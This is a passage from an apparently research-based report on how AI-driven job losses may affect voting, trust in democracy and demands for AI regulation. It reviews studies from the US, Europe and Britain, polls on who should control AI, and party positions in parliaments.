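An employer might keep a translator on the same salary but have her correct drafts written by AI. Unemployment and retraining schemes would pay her nothing, because her income has not changed. But a skill that took her years to learn is now valued less, and she may expect her job to disappear. She also remains likely to vote, whereas in the European surveys of automation risk, people already in hardship often did not.

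The status account also implies that a country can have a backlash even if AI creates as many jobs as it destroys. Kurer and Palier (2019) argue that technological change produces political grievances whether its long-term effects turn out to be good or bad. The account is hard to test because the same events usually threaten both income and status. Mutz and Morgan could not agree about the 2016 American election for the same reason.

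### When a whole community loses its livelihood

An outbreak of plant disease in southern Italy comes closer to separating the two, because it did far more damage to community life than to average incomes. *Without Roots* (Cremaschi, Bariletto and De Vries, 2025) studies *Xylella*, a bacterium that scientists first identified in Puglia in 2013. By 2018 it had infected about 6.5 million of the 11 million olive trees in the affected area.

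The researchers compared 133 infected municipalities with 118 uninfected ones across six national elections from 2001 to 2022. The far-right vote had followed similar trends in both groups before the outbreak. Afterwards it rose by 2.2 percentage points more in the infected municipalities. Turnout also rose, by 3.8 points.

Average income in the infected places fell by only about 1%, but other losses were larger. In the worst-hit areas, about 80% of owners had just 50 to 70 trees, which they used mainly to make oil for their families. People in the two towns the researchers visited described the end of family harvests and of queuing together at the mill. One said he felt as if he were "walking in an open-air cemetery". The number of residents aged 20 to 35 also fell by up to about 3%, as young people moved away.

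The Italian government paid compensation, and by 2022 it had allocated €243 million to manage the emergency. Cremaschi and colleagues think that payments to large producers are one reason why incomes fell so little. The far right still gained support, but this is not a fair test of full compensation because the payments were slow and the total was only about a fifth of the estimated losses, which were up to €1.2 billion over the first four years. The researchers also didn't compare places that received more relief with places that received less.

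They did compare places with better and worse public services, using the driving time to the nearest town or group of towns with a major railway station, a full hospital and a high school.

| Distance from public services | Extra far-right vote after the outbreak |
|---|---|
| Nearest third of municipalities | No significant change |
| Middle third | 1.8 points |
| Farthest third | 4.3 points |

The pattern remained when they took account of income, education, age and how rural each place was.

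To find out why, they spent three weeks interviewing people in two infected towns about 20 kilometers apart, which they call Querceto and Prosopo. The far right had gained strongly in Querceto but not in Prosopo. People in Querceto had long believed that the state neglected them, and they traced the neglect to the years after the Second World War, when a senator from a neighboring town concentrated public services there. Many saw the slow response to the disease as more neglect, and some suspected a plot. People in Prosopo, which had a railway and had received public money in the 1980s, were also unhappy with how politicians handled the outbreak, but they saw it as a misfortune.

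Comparing two towns cannot prove the explanation, especially as their local governments also leaned in different political directions. The local politicians who saw the statistical results did not believe the disease had changed votes. But evidence from a separate Italian reform supports the explanation. According to Bocconi University, the far right gained in municipalities that had to run their public services jointly, which reduced access to some of them. Cremaschi concludes that declining public services push voters to the radical right directly, and also affect how they interpret later shocks.

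Good public services may therefore protect against a backlash in a way that payments to individuals do not. This lesson applies best if AI eliminates the main source of work in particular towns, such as those that depend on call centers, and less well if hiring slows across many places.

### What would people accept in exchange for their jobs?

In June and July 2026, Jacobs surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in the United Kingdom, the United States, Denmark and India, about 2,000 in each. Google DeepMind, an AI developer, supported the survey, and Jacobs is affiliated with the company and the University of Oxford.

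Respondents rated how important different things were to their working lives. Jacobs used the answers to classify 6,224 workers by what they valued most:

- purpose, learning or contributing to society: 33%
- pay and benefits: 26%
- belonging and contact with other people: 23%
- status or recognition: 17%

The share who mainly valued pay ranged from 38% in the United States to 19% in Denmark and 15% in India, where the online sample was mostly educated, urban office workers. These figures understate how much people care about money. Almost a third of the classified workers gave their top score to more than one category, and Jacobs placed them in whichever of those categories got fewer top scores overall, which was often not pay. Many people outside the 26% therefore rated pay as highly as anything else.

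The survey then asked workers whether they would quit for a guaranteed income. The offer started at 60% of their current salary and rose in steps of 10 points to 120%, with their benefits protected. Just over half would quit for 80% of their salary or less, and about three-quarters for 100% or less. One in five would not quit even for 120%. Workers motivated by purpose refused most often (23%), against 14% of those motivated by pay.

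Jacobs explains these choices with a model in which a job provides more than money. Put in dollars, it is:

payment needed = salary + (non-financial value of the job − non-financial value of life without it)

Suppose someone earns $50,000 a year and would pay $15,000 of it to keep the purpose and company their job provides. If the free time and other company they would have without work are worth $5,000 to them, they would need $60,000 a year to quit, or 120% of their salary. If those are worth $25,000, they would quit for $40,000, or 80%.

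If the first person loses the job and receives $30,000 a year in benefits, they are $30,000 worse off by their own estimate. Replacing their whole salary would still leave them $10,000 worse off. Cutting the benefits would increase their loss, which fits the British evidence.

For most workers, however, the answers suggest that full pay would be enough. This is encouraging for compensation, but quitting by choice is easier to accept than being replaced. Someone who quits can also hope to return, which may be impossible once AI does the work. The question was also hypothetical, so some people may have overstated how attached they are to their jobs.

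### Does fear of AI lead to populist votes?

Jacobs also asked people about their political views. The survey measured fear of AI by whether people expected AI to replace their own job within ten years, and whether they expected it to harm the number and quality of jobs in their industry. The table shows how each fear was related to political views, after adjusting for age, sex, education, income and working hours.

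| Political view | Expects AI to replace own job | Expects AI to harm jobs in own industry |
|---|---|---|
| The system is rigged for the rich and powerful (UK only) | No significant link | More common in all four groups of workers |
| Broken institutions should be torn down (UK only) | No significant link | More common among workers motivated by pay or purpose |
| Intends to vote for a right-wing or populist party (all four countries) | No significant link | Less common among workers motivated by purpose or status; no significant link in the other two groups |

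Workers who feared for their industry were more likely to distrust the system, but no more likely to support a populist party. Among workers motivated by purpose, the odds of intending to vote for one were about 18% lower for each standard deviation increase in pessimism about their industry. In Britain, pessimistic workers motivated by pay or purpose also favored more redistribution, so their discontent could help the left.

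Expecting to be replaced may be a poor measure of fear. Of the people who expected AI to take their job and were motivated by purpose, community or status, about half thought AI would increase the amount of work in their industry. Some of them may know AI well and be confident of finding other work.

Jacobs expected people who value work for more than money to react more strongly to the threat of AI. When they expected harm to their industry, their pessimism about AI's effect on politics did rise more than that of workers motivated by pay, but their belief that the system is rigged did not rise significantly more. Workers motivated by pay were the most pessimistic about AI's political effects to begin with. If anything, this favors compensation, because the people money could satisfy are among the most discontented.

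Each person answered the survey only once, so the results cannot show that fear of AI caused any of these views. People who already distrust the system may also expect the worst from AI. The survey also did not measure whether people's politics change after they receive payments.

### What payments can and cannot do

Compensation would probably reduce a backlash but not prevent it. It can keep people who lose jobs out of poverty, and the British cuts suggest that withdrawing it is politically dangerous. A government that pays workers displaced by AI only temporarily could therefore face more anger when the payments end than if it had promised less. The payments may also be too small. Most workers in Jacobs's survey wanted at least 70% of their salary to leave voluntarily, and many unemployment schemes pay less or stop after some months.

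Payments also have to reach the people who lose out. A graduate who never gets a first job because firms are hiring less has no previous salary for a scheme to replace, and may not qualify for unemployment insurance. A guaranteed income for everyone would reach that graduate but would cost far more. Political parties rarely propose any compensation for AI job losses.

Money alone will not give a translator back the standing of her profession or bring young people back to a declining town. Gingrich proposes helping people become winners in the new economy instead of only compensating them for losing, for instance by creating good jobs they can move into. But voters may not ask for this. Busemeyer, Gandenberger and colleagues argue in *Preferred policy responses to technological change* that people who feel threatened by technology can be expected to want more compensation and less social investment,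 such as spending on education and training. Workers who fear they will soon lose their jobs have good reason to prefer money now to training that may help them years later.

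## Has AI changed votes or trust in democracy so far?

AI may already have changed some votes, but researchers disagree about which parties gained. In the United States, Democrats did better where employers advertised more AI jobs. In Europe, one study links exposure to AI with votes for mainstream conservatives and another with votes for the radical right. In experiments, people who read that AI will replace workers reported less trust in democracy than people who read that it will create jobs.

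### American counties with more AI hiring

Antoniades, Balcazar and colleagues (2025), in *The Electoral Consequences of AI Adoption*, compared the presidential elections of 2020 and 2024 in 2,715 American counties. They did not measure how many jobs AI could do. They counted online job advertisements that ask for AI skills, and calculated:

growth in a county's AI hiring = the sum, over all occupations, of (rise in the share of the occupation's job advertisements that ask for AI skills × the occupation's share of the county's workers in about 2009)

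If 10% of a county's workers are accountants, and the share of accounting job ads that mention AI skills rises from 1% to 2%, the county's AI hiring score is 0.1 percentage points, or about one standard deviation. In counties that scored one standard deviation higher, the Democratic vote share rose by 3.4 points relative to other counties, and Democrats were 6.4 points more likely to win a county they had lost before. Kamala Harris, the Democratic candidate, still lost the election, so AI hiring at most softened the national swing against the party.

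Antoniades and colleagues give two explanations for the gain. One is economic voting, in which people reward the party in power when the local economy does well. Joe Biden, a Democrat, was president, so Democrats got the credit. The estimated gain was largest, at about 5 points, in counties where Republicans had won more than 70% of the vote. Surveys support the economic voting explanation. Where AI hiring grew, moderates and independents became more likely to approve of Biden, less likely to report being unemployed and more positive about the economy.

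The other channel is the arrival of educated workers, as AI jobs tend to attract graduates, who lean Democratic. In Democratic strongholds, the share of residents with a university education rose with AI hiring, and the party's vote share rose by about 2 points. In Republican strongholds, the share with a university education did not rise with AI hiring.

Economic voting changes people's choices, while migration, as in declining factory towns, mostly moves votes from one place to another. Economic voting also has no fixed political direction, so the same growth should help Republicans under a Republican president, while arriving graduates should still help Democrats. The 2024 election results cannot be used to separate the two effects because both favored the same party.

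It is hard to believe that AI hiring alone caused an effect this large. One standard deviation is about one more AI advertisement per thousand job advertisements, so a county with 10,000 job advertisements and 50,000 voters would gain 10 AI advertisements and 1,700 Democratic votes. AI hiring must therefore reflect something larger, such as a wave of new investment, or some other difference between these counties and the rest.

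Antoniades and colleagues used each county's own change in AI hiring, whereas the import studies used the national change. A county that boomed after 2020 for unrelated reasons could therefore show a large rise in AI hiring and also reward the president. The researchers adjusted for Chinese imports, robots, education and Covid-19, and they found no similar effect between 2016 and 2020, before most firms had adopted AI. These checks account well for differences that existed before 2020 but less well for a boom that began later, so the direction of the result is more believable than its size.

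### Why two European studies disagree

In *The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence*, Lall (2026) notes that many people fear AI will destroy jobs, but workers in highly exposed occupations tend to expect it to make them more productive, raise their pay and improve their prospects. Such workers have less reason to want redistribution. In Western Europe, Lall found that people in more exposed occupations were less likely to support redistribution, left-wing parties or the populist right, and more likely to support the mainstream right. British graduates who gained from office software also moved toward the Conservatives.

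Padilla, in *How does AI occupational exposure impact workers’ political behaviour?*, found the opposite for the radical right. Across three rounds of the European Social Survey in 26 countries, support for radical-right parties was higher among workers in occupations more exposed to AI. This seemed to be because exposed workers were more likely to blame migration for their troubles and trusted politics less. *Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI* describes a similar pattern, in which the 37.5% of respondents who thought that AI replaces workers and lowers wages also favored restricting immigration.

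Lall and Padilla may disagree partly because of when people were surveyed. Padilla used survey rounds conducted between 2016 and 2022, before ChatGPT's release, so those respondents could not have been reacting to chatbots like it. Some may have been reacting to earlier automation in the same occupations, or to something else about their jobs.

The countries differ too. Lall studied Western Europe, while Padilla's 26 countries include others with different parties and labor markets.

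The two may also have counted different people as exposed. Padilla compared the tasks in each occupation with the capabilities described in patents. A patent for software that spots faulty parts would raise a factory inspector's exposure score, while a measure based on what chatbots can write would raise a copywriter's. *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* reports that forecasts of which occupations are vulnerable to AI differ widely. Two researchers using different measures could therefore reach different conclusions about the same voters.

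The choice of controls could even reverse a result, because exposed workers are more educated and graduates vote less for the radical right. Suppose that graduates hold 80% of the jobs in exposed occupations and 20% in the others, and that the radical right's support is as follows:

| | Exposed occupations | Other occupations |
|---|---|---|
| Graduates | 8% | 5% |
| Non-graduates | 24% | 20% |
| All workers | 11.2% | 17% |

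Across all workers, greater exposure is associated with less support for the radical right, but among workers with the same education, it is associated with more. Both patterns are accurate, but comparing workers with the same education comes closer to showing the effect of exposure itself.

Lall argues that exposed workers lean toward the mainstream right because they expect to gain. If they came to expect losses, it would follow that they would be more likely to support redistribution and parties that promise it, including a populist right that has become friendlier to the welfare state.

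### The exposed are now educated and urban

AI exposure is highest in big cities with many office workers, whereas import competition and robots did the most damage in factory regions. *The political geography of AI exposure* (Muro, Jones and Methkupally, 2026), a report from the Brookings Institution, a Washington research organization, scored American counties by how people use Claude in the occupations common there. It counted tasks that people hand over to the chatbot twice as much as tasks they do together with it.

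Of the 100 most exposed counties, 62 voted Democratic in 2024, compared with fewer than one in five counties nationwide. Those 62 hold 75% of the 100 counties' population and include Manhattan, San Francisco and the counties around Seattle and Minneapolis. The least exposed states, such as Mississippi, Wyoming and North Dakota, mostly vote Republican.

The correlation mostly reflects where graduates work, and Muro and colleagues say it does not show that AI makes people vote Democratic. Bloom and Makridis (2026), in *The Politics of AI*, found a similar pattern among individual workers in a large Gallup panel. At the end of 2025, 27.8% of Democrats and 22.5% of Republicans used AI at work at least weekly, but the gap disappeared among people with the same education, industry and occupation. Almost equal shares of Democrats (14.1%) and Republicans (13.1%) feared losing their jobs to technology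 within five years. An update with data from early 2026 found that perceived risk had become the only partisan difference that education and occupation did not explain.

Which elections AI could affect depends partly on where the exposed jobs are. Extra votes in Manhattan or San Francisco rarely matter in a presidential election, because New York and California already vote Democratic by wide margins. Among the swing states, Arizona and Georgia are in the 15 most exposed states, while Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, the states at the center of the import and robot studies, are only moderately exposed. Exposure is higher in the suburbs than statewide. According to Fortune (2026), research led by Bhaskar Chakravorti at Tufts University found clusters of vulnerable office jobs around Philadelphia, Atlanta, Phoenix and Detroit. Voters in those suburbs often decide who wins their states.

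Angry voters in such places don't necessarily move right. *A Brookings paper just accidentally explained Zohran Mamdani* (Lichtenberg, 2026) connected the Brookings map to New York's Democratic primaries of June 2026, in which candidates backed by Mamdani, the city's democratic socialist mayor, defeated sitting members of Congress. Lichtenberg argues that anxious professionals were voting out of frustration. This is plausible, but the map shows only that exposed workers and left-wing voters live in the same city. They may not be the same people, and New Yorkers have other reasons for frustration, such as high rents.

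Few Americans say that AI decides their vote. In a survey by the Republican polling firm Cygnal after the November 2026 midterms, AI came last among the things that drove people's votes, at 1% (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). AI may still have had an effect, because a voter who cannot find a first job may name the economy even if AI is part of the reason they cannot find one.

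### Do threatened graduates move right or left?

Graduates usually support mainstream or left-wing parties, and the import shocks turned them against democracy less than other people. If AI threatens their jobs, they may not respond politically as factory workers did. *Technological vulnerability among the higher-educated* (Knotz, 2025) tested this with an OECD survey of 27 countries from October and November 2022, just before ChatGPT's release. Respondents said how likely it was that a robot, software, an algorithm or AI would replace their job within five years. About a third of both graduates and other workers thought this likely.

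Graduates who felt replaceable were more likely to support populist or radical-right parties. The effect was to raise their odds of doing so by about 22%, after adjusting for income, industry, age, sex and place. To see what that means, suppose that 20% of non-graduates who feel secure in their jobs support such parties. Knotz's estimates then imply support of about:

- 19% among non-graduates who feel replaceable
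- 13.5% among graduates who feel secure
- 16% among graduates who feel replaceable

Fear of replacement closed roughly half the gap between graduates and other workers, but it made almost no difference among non-graduates. That is surprising because the robot studies found their clearest effects among less educated workers. However, those studies measured people's actual exposure, while Knotz measured how exposed people felt.

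Knotz surveyed people only once, so some graduates may have been pessimistic about their jobs because they already distrusted the system. Knotz suspects that threats make graduates more authoritarian, but did not ask questions that could test this. Changes in graduates' views on unemployment benefits, training and similar policies explained only a small part of the effect. Jacobs surveyed people after chatbots had become common and found no link between fear of replacement and support for right-wing or populist parties.

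Evidence that follows the same people over time suggests a shift to the left. *From Aspiration to Disillusion?* (Inglese, 2025) uses a British panel survey with 29 rounds between 2017 and 2024. For each person's field of study, Inglese estimated how exposed to AI its typical jobs are and how demand for them changed after ChatGPT's release. Using field of study instead of current job includes people who never got such a job, as the measure of individual exposure to robots also does.

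After ChatGPT's release, people from fields more exposed to AI became slightly more supportive of redistribution. Support rose by about 0.02 points on a five-point scale for each standard deviation of exposure, equivalent to two people in every hundred moving up one point. The effect was clear with one of Inglese's three exposure indices, weaker with another and absent with the third. Inglese found no sign of a shift to Reform UK, Britain's main radical-right party, and Labour gained about 1 percentage point on only one index. Inglese compares this pattern to voting against the party in power, since Labour was in opposition until July 2024.

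In an experiment with 1,041 British adults, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) found that people who tried generative AI did not feel more at risk and became more positive about the technology. But they also placed themselves further left and supported progressive social policies more. They seem to have been thinking about AI's effect on society, as voters near closed factories were thinking about their region.

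The table lists the main studies of votes and party support.

| Study | Place | What counts as more AI | Political change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antoniades and colleagues | United States | Growth in advertisements for AI skills | More votes for Democrats, then in office |
| Lall | Western Europe | Exposure of a person's occupation | More support for the mainstream right, less for the left and populist right |
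| Padilla | 26 European countries | Overlap between patents and a job's tasks | More support for the radical right |
| Knotz | 27 countries | Graduates' fear that technology will replace them | More support for the populist and radical right |
| Inglese | Britain | Exposure of a person's field of study | Slightly more support for redistribution, no gain for Reform UK |

Much of the disagreement makes sense if people respond to whether they are gaining or losing. Governing or mainstream parties did well where AI brought hiring or hopes of higher pay, while people who felt threatened moved right in some cases and left in others. Padilla's result is harder to explain this way, because exposure alone does not show whether workers felt threatened.

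Graduates whose jobs are threatened by AI may split politically, depending on what their country's parties offer and whom they blame. Graduates vote more often than other people, so even a modest reaction among them could affect elections.

### Does fear of job losses lower trust in democracy?

The best evidence on trust comes from *Perceiving AI as labor-replacing reduces democratic legitimacy and political engagement* (Granulo, Raff and Fuchs, 2026). The researchers began with a survey of 37,079 people in 38 European countries. In most of these countries, the prevailing view was that AI destroys more jobs than it creates. People who held this view were less satisfied with how democracy works and less politically engaged with technology, such as in discussions about it. The link remained after the researchers adjusted for political views, social background and attitudes to technology.

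Because a survey cannot show which view came first, the researchers also ran two experiments on nationally representative samples, with 1,202 people in the United Kingdom and 1,200 in the United States. They randomly assigned participants to see a future in which AI replaces human labor or one in which it creates new jobs. In both countries, people who saw AI replacing workers reported a greater loss of trust in democracy and were less willing to take part in political decisions about AI.

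Given the sample sizes, and assuming half of each sample saw each future, the groups had to differ by roughly 0.11 standard deviations for the result to be statistically significant. That is nearly 0.3 points on a scale from 0 to 10 with a standard deviation of 2.5 points. The estimated effects were probably at least this large, and chance is an unlikely explanation because the result was the same in two countries.

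But the experiments compared a gloomy message with a hopeful one and had no control group that read neither. Suppose average trust in democracy is 5.0 out of 10 without any message, 4.9 after reading about lost jobs and 5.3 after reading about new ones. The experiment would find a gap of 0.4 points, but the gloomy message would have caused only 0.1 of it. The hopeful message may well have had the larger effect, because most Europeans already think AI destroys jobs, and the claim that it will create them may be new to them.

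The researchers draw a hopeful conclusion from the same results. Granulo says in a University of Vienna press release that people's beliefs about AI are not fixed, and that communication could stress that democratic choices can shape AI's effect on work. The message would help only if people believed it. A government that promised new jobs shortly before large layoffs could lose more trust than one that had said nothing.

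Lower trust in democracy does not necessarily mean support for autocracy, since someone may distrust democratic institutions because they seem too slow to protect workers. Support for a leader who can ignore parliament and elections rose with import shocks in Western Europe, but Granulo and colleagues did not report such a rise.

The fall in political engagement may matter as much as the fall in trust. Robots seem to have similarly reduced turnout in American counties. People who withdraw from politics will not vote for a strongman, but they will not defend courts and parliaments either. If the people most worried about AI take less part in decisions about it, governments and companies will face less pressure to accept limits on how they use it.

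### Why growing labor demand cannot show what mass layoffs would do

Almost all the evidence on AI and votes comes from years when AI was adding jobs in many places or had not yet affected employment. Antoniades and colleagues note that their results cover only the early stage of AI adoption, when educated workers were still benefiting. In their theory, voters would turn against the party in power if AI weakened labor markets. Educated workers would also have less reason to move to AI centers, so Democrats' gain from this migration would shrink or reverse.

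Researchers also can't estimate the effect of job losses by reversing the effect of job gains. In the American data, one standard deviation more AI hiring is associated with 3.4 more points for Democrats. Extending that trend in a straight line would predict that the governing party loses 3.4 points after an equal loss of jobs, but no county in the data had mass layoffs from AI, so this prediction is untested. The actual drop in votes could be larger, because people may mind losing what they have more than they value gaining the same amount. It could also be smaller, because some people in severe hardship stop voting.

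So far, AI has mainly slowed the hiring of young workers, who are a small part of the electorate. Mass displacement would also reach experienced workers. The studies of factory regions are probably a better guide to its political effects than the 2024 election.

It may also be too early to see an effect. The 2024 election came only two years after ChatGPT's release. In American districts hit by Chinese imports, Republicans gained seats only after the surge in imports had largely ended. If AI eliminated the jobs of many experienced workers, voters might mostly punish whoever was in office at the next election. A lasting move toward authoritarian parties could take several more elections to appear.

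## What do voters want done about AI, and which parties offer it?

A backlash against AI would help authoritarian parties most if they offered what the voters behind it wanted. In surveys, most people want rules for AI, and few Americans would leave those rules to the president. In parliaments, radical-right parties mostly call for faster adoption of AI, while the radical left most clearly favors restricting it.

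### Who should have power over AI?

*Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety* (Sacchi and Buzzelli, 2026) describes a survey of 24,493 people in nine European countries, the United States and South Korea. In every country, a majority favored an independent authority to monitor and regulate generative AI. Support ranged from around 60% in Italy and South Korea to more than 80% in the United Kingdom. The fieldwork began in 2024, so the answers were not a reaction to the debate in September 2026, when the heads of leading AI companies called for stronger safeguards.

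Respondents also said how strictly governments should regulate AI at work under different assumptions about jobs and profits. They wanted the strictest rules when firms cut jobs without raising profits, and much looser rules when AI also created new jobs. This was true across the political spectrum, although left-leaning people wanted stricter rules than people on the right. Respondents were less strict when layoffs made firms richer, which suggests they were weighing the economy's gains against workers' losses more than resenting rich companies. Demand for strict rules could therefore rise quickly if AI destroys jobs without creating others, and fall if employment holds up.

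In a US poll by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC, about eight in ten adults thought it very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Only about half thought it very important to promote innovation, and slightly fewer to compete with China (Fortune, 2026, *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast*). About three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast.

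Support for "human control" of AI is weak evidence of the kind of government people want, because the phrase does not specify which humans. A dictator who commanded the strongest AI systems would be keeping them under human control. People who ask for an independent regulator want checked power, the opposite of authoritarian control, but those who want "the government" to decide may be picturing either an agency bound by law or a president who gives orders.

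Two American polls gave people more specific choices. Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) reports the polling company's June 2026 survey of 1,690 adults, taken while the government was in a dispute with Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, over the safety of a new model. Balara's *Voters say go slow on AI development* (2025) reports a Fox News poll that asked 1,001 registered voters who should regulate AI. The table sorts the answers by the kind of power they would create.

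| Proposal | Support | Kind of power |
|---|---|---|
| An independent authority regulates generative AI (11 countries) | About 60% to more than 80% | Checked |
| Independent third parties review the most powerful models (US) | 89% | Checked |
| The government can block the release of a risky AI system (US) | 81% | Unclear, because it depends on whether companies could appeal to a court |
| The government has the final say in safety disputes with AI companies (US) | 49%, against 15% for the companies | Unclear, for the same reason |
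| Congress regulates AI (US) | 24% | Checked |
| The president regulates AI (US) | 11% | Closest to unchecked |

In the Fox News poll, no answer came close to a majority. The technology industry was chosen by 28%, state governments by 26%, and the president, the least popular regulator offered, by 11%. Even those who chose the president did not necessarily want unchecked presidential power, since presidents normally regulate through agencies that courts can overrule.

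The 49% who would give the government the final say are harder to classify. Democrats (53%) and Republicans (52%) gave this answer about equally often, although the president was a Republican whom most Democrats opposed. This suggests many Democrats were thinking of the government as an institution, or trusted the companies less. Only 9% of respondents believed the companies' own proposals for regulation were a genuine attempt to protect the public.

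Many Americans want the government to do more about AI but doubt that it will act well. In another poll, Fox News found that 63% of voters lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly, a share that has changed little since 2023. A survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 53% of Republicans thought the government had done too little about AI, as did even 43% of people who expected AI's effects to be very positive. A strongman could exploit this frustration by promising to get things done. But people who doubt the government's competence may also hesitate to give it more power, and the small vote for the president fits this second possibility better.

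Many Americans also worry that AI could concentrate power. The Future of Life Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) surveyed 2,000 American adults about AI that can do the work of skilled experts. After reading a description of this technology, 63% called a massive concentration of wealth and power a good reason not to build it, and 61% said the same of mass unemployment. When asked who should decide whether and how to develop it, people most often chose international scientific organizations, national regulatory agencies and independent scientific organizations. The institute campaigns for limits on advanced AI, and the survey gave people a list of risks instead of asking what worried them, so it may overstate their concern. Still, people with these preferences seem unlikely to want one person to take charge of AI.

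### Does support for public ownership mean support for a takeover?

Public ownership is the demand that sounds most like a government takeover, and it is popular. In the Verasight survey, 69% supported a law requiring AI companies to transfer half of their stock to a fund owned by the American public, including 82% of Democrats, 77% of independents and 59% of Republicans. Among randomly chosen respondents who were told that the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders had proposed the idea, support was 64% overall and 48% among Republicans.

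The question described who would own the stock, but the bill would also give the government power over the companies. Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) quotes Sanders as saying that the government would use its voting shares and an equal number of board seats to block harmful decisions and push for helpful ones. Fortune (2026) reports that the revenue would go toward cash payments and public goods. A respondent who expected a yearly payment could have supported the fund without wanting officials to run AI companies.

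With half of the votes, the government could block a company's plans but would need some support from the other owners to pass its own. As with a regulator, the check on that power would depend on whether the president could dismiss the people who used it. If so, one person would have a veto over the country's leading AI companies. The poll did not ask who should cast the fund's votes, so the 69% are not evidence of support for a takeover. Fortune (2026) reported that David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, warned that nationalization would speed up a fusion of companies and government.

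### Do political messages about AI mobilize people?

People can want politicians to act without putting pressure on them. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. In the comparison group of about 3,300 people, who read no political message, 66% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, and 64% thought politicians should intervene on automation or AI.

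The other respondents read a short statement by an invented politician. In the optimistic version, the politician predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised to promote the technology. In the pessimistic version, the politician predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions, and promised to protect workers. A balanced version combined the two. Everyone could then choose to sign one of three Change.org petitions, each matching one of the statements, or none. The table shows how each message changed the answers.

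| Message | Politicians should intervene | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 45% |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 points | No significant change |
| Balanced | +4.0 points | −3.5 points |
| Optimistic | −2.6 points | −3.0 points |

The pessimistic politician persuaded more people that the government should act, but did not make people more willing to sign anything. The optimistic and balanced messages made people less willing to sign, mainly those who had no clear opinion about AI beforehand. This suggests that hearing an argument left some of them less sure what to support.

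The messages also narrowed divisions, because the pessimistic one raised concern about job losses mostly among optimists and the optimistic one reduced it among pessimists. Among people willing to sign a petition, the balanced message raised the share choosing the balanced petition by 6.1 points, and the optimistic message raised it by 3.9 points. Battiston and colleagues conclude that populist parties have little reason to campaign on AI, since most of the public holds moderate views about it.

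That conclusion may not hold if AI starts to eliminate many jobs. The messages increased polarization among people in occupations highly exposed to AI, who would probably be at the center of any backlash. The invented politician also blamed nobody, whereas a real populist would blame someone, and experiments on offshoring suggest that people react more strongly when an out-group benefits from their losses. When the researchers questioned 2,991 of the respondents again about two months later, the messages no longer affected their policy preferences. The effects of one statement are therefore weak evidence of what years of campaigning could do.

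Willingness to sign a petition is also a poor measure of action. About 43% of all respondents said they would sign one, but only around 3% did. Of those who signed, 52% chose the balanced petition, which supported both innovation and protection, while 36% chose the one that was pessimistic about AI and 12% chose the optimistic one.

### What are parties offering?

In *Meeting the Coming Wave*, Chueri and Törnberg (2026) examined how parties talk about AI and work, using 1,514,950 speeches from 33 national parliaments made between January 2023 and April 2026. A keyword search found 19,411 speeches that might concern AI or automation, and a language model identified the 5,317 that connected the technology with work. The model then recorded whether each speech presented AI as a threat or an opportunity, and what kind of response it proposed. A researcher coded 538 speeches by hand and agreed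 with the model 97.8% of the time on whether a speech was about AI and work.

| Response | Share of proposals | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Enablement and investment | 55.2% | Help for firms adopting AI, computing infrastructure |
| Regulation and restriction | 21.8% | Workplace safeguards, bans, taxes on robots |
| Training | 20.6% | Retraining, education in AI skills |
| Compensation | 2.3% | Unemployment insurance, shorter working hours |

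Even the proposals for regulation were mostly not about jobs. The largest group, 36%, concerned copyright, the creative industries and the media, while 27% concerned safeguards against job losses. Proposals to restrict AI to protect jobs therefore made up only about 6% of all proposals (0.218 × 0.272). Including compensation, about 8% of proposals would directly protect or pay displaced workers. By contrast, voters in the survey of 11 countries changed their views on regulation depending on what AI did to jobs. Chueri and Törnberg caution that surveys and speeches from different countries and years cannot prove that parties are ignoring their voters, but the difference is large.

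The parties disagreed most about whether AI was good or bad for workers. About nine in ten radical-left speeches that took a clear view presented AI as a threat, and radical-left parties mainly called for regulation. Conservative, liberal, Christian-democratic and radical-right parties presented AI as an opportunity in 80–86% of such speeches and as a threat in about a third (a speech could do both). Social democrats mentioned threats and opportunities about equally often but leaned toward promoting adoption. Greens were more worried than social democrats and called for regulation about as often as for investment.

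The radical right's position is surprising, because workers exposed to robots have often moved toward these parties. Chueri and Törnberg think the parties are using their existing language about national competition, sovereignty and the danger of falling behind, which suits a party that wants the country to build AI. Rules on worker representation and workplace rights fit less easily with what these parties usually promise.

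These patterns come from a period when AI was still a minor subject. The share of speeches that discussed AI and work rose from about 0.2% in 2023 to about 0.6% in early 2026. Parties in government were also more positive about AI than parties in opposition, so a party's position may change when it wins or loses office. Public opinion in continental Europe is also unsettled. *Europeans Are More Pragmatic About AI Than Their Prophets* (Dessewffy, 2026) reports that between 41% and 45% of people in Germany, France, Poland, Italy and Hungary gave neutral or "don't know" answers about AI's merits. Dessewffy also found that left-wing hostility to AI is mainly American and British, so radical-left parties in continental Europe may be more critical of AI than their own voters are.

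### Unusual alliances in the United States

American opposition to AI follows party lines less closely than speeches in parliaments do. The left's most restrictive proposal came in March 2026, when Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill to halt construction of new data centers, the large buildings full of computers that AI requires. McGuire's *The Coming AI Backlash* describes the halt as lasting until strong regulations are in place.

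The power the bill would create is subject to checks, because Congress would have to pass the bill and could repeal it. Stopping new data centers would also give nobody command of the AI systems that already exist. But the bill may be stricter than most voters want. In Navigator Research's *Views of AI and data centers*, a statement that the country should build data centers while protecting consumers and making technology companies pay their share had a net score of +44 (positive answers minus negative ones), while a statement in favor of slowing or stopping construction scored only +4.

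On the right, the sharpest criticism comes from outside the government. In September 2026 Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, and Sanders both gave keynotes at a Washington conference that demanded a stop to AI. In *The rise of AI populism* (Mining Journal, 2026), former labor secretary Robert Reich noted that both attacked the "corporate oligarchs" behind the technology. Reich thinks that anger at a system rigged against working people is the strongest force in American politics, and that AI has become the main example of that system.

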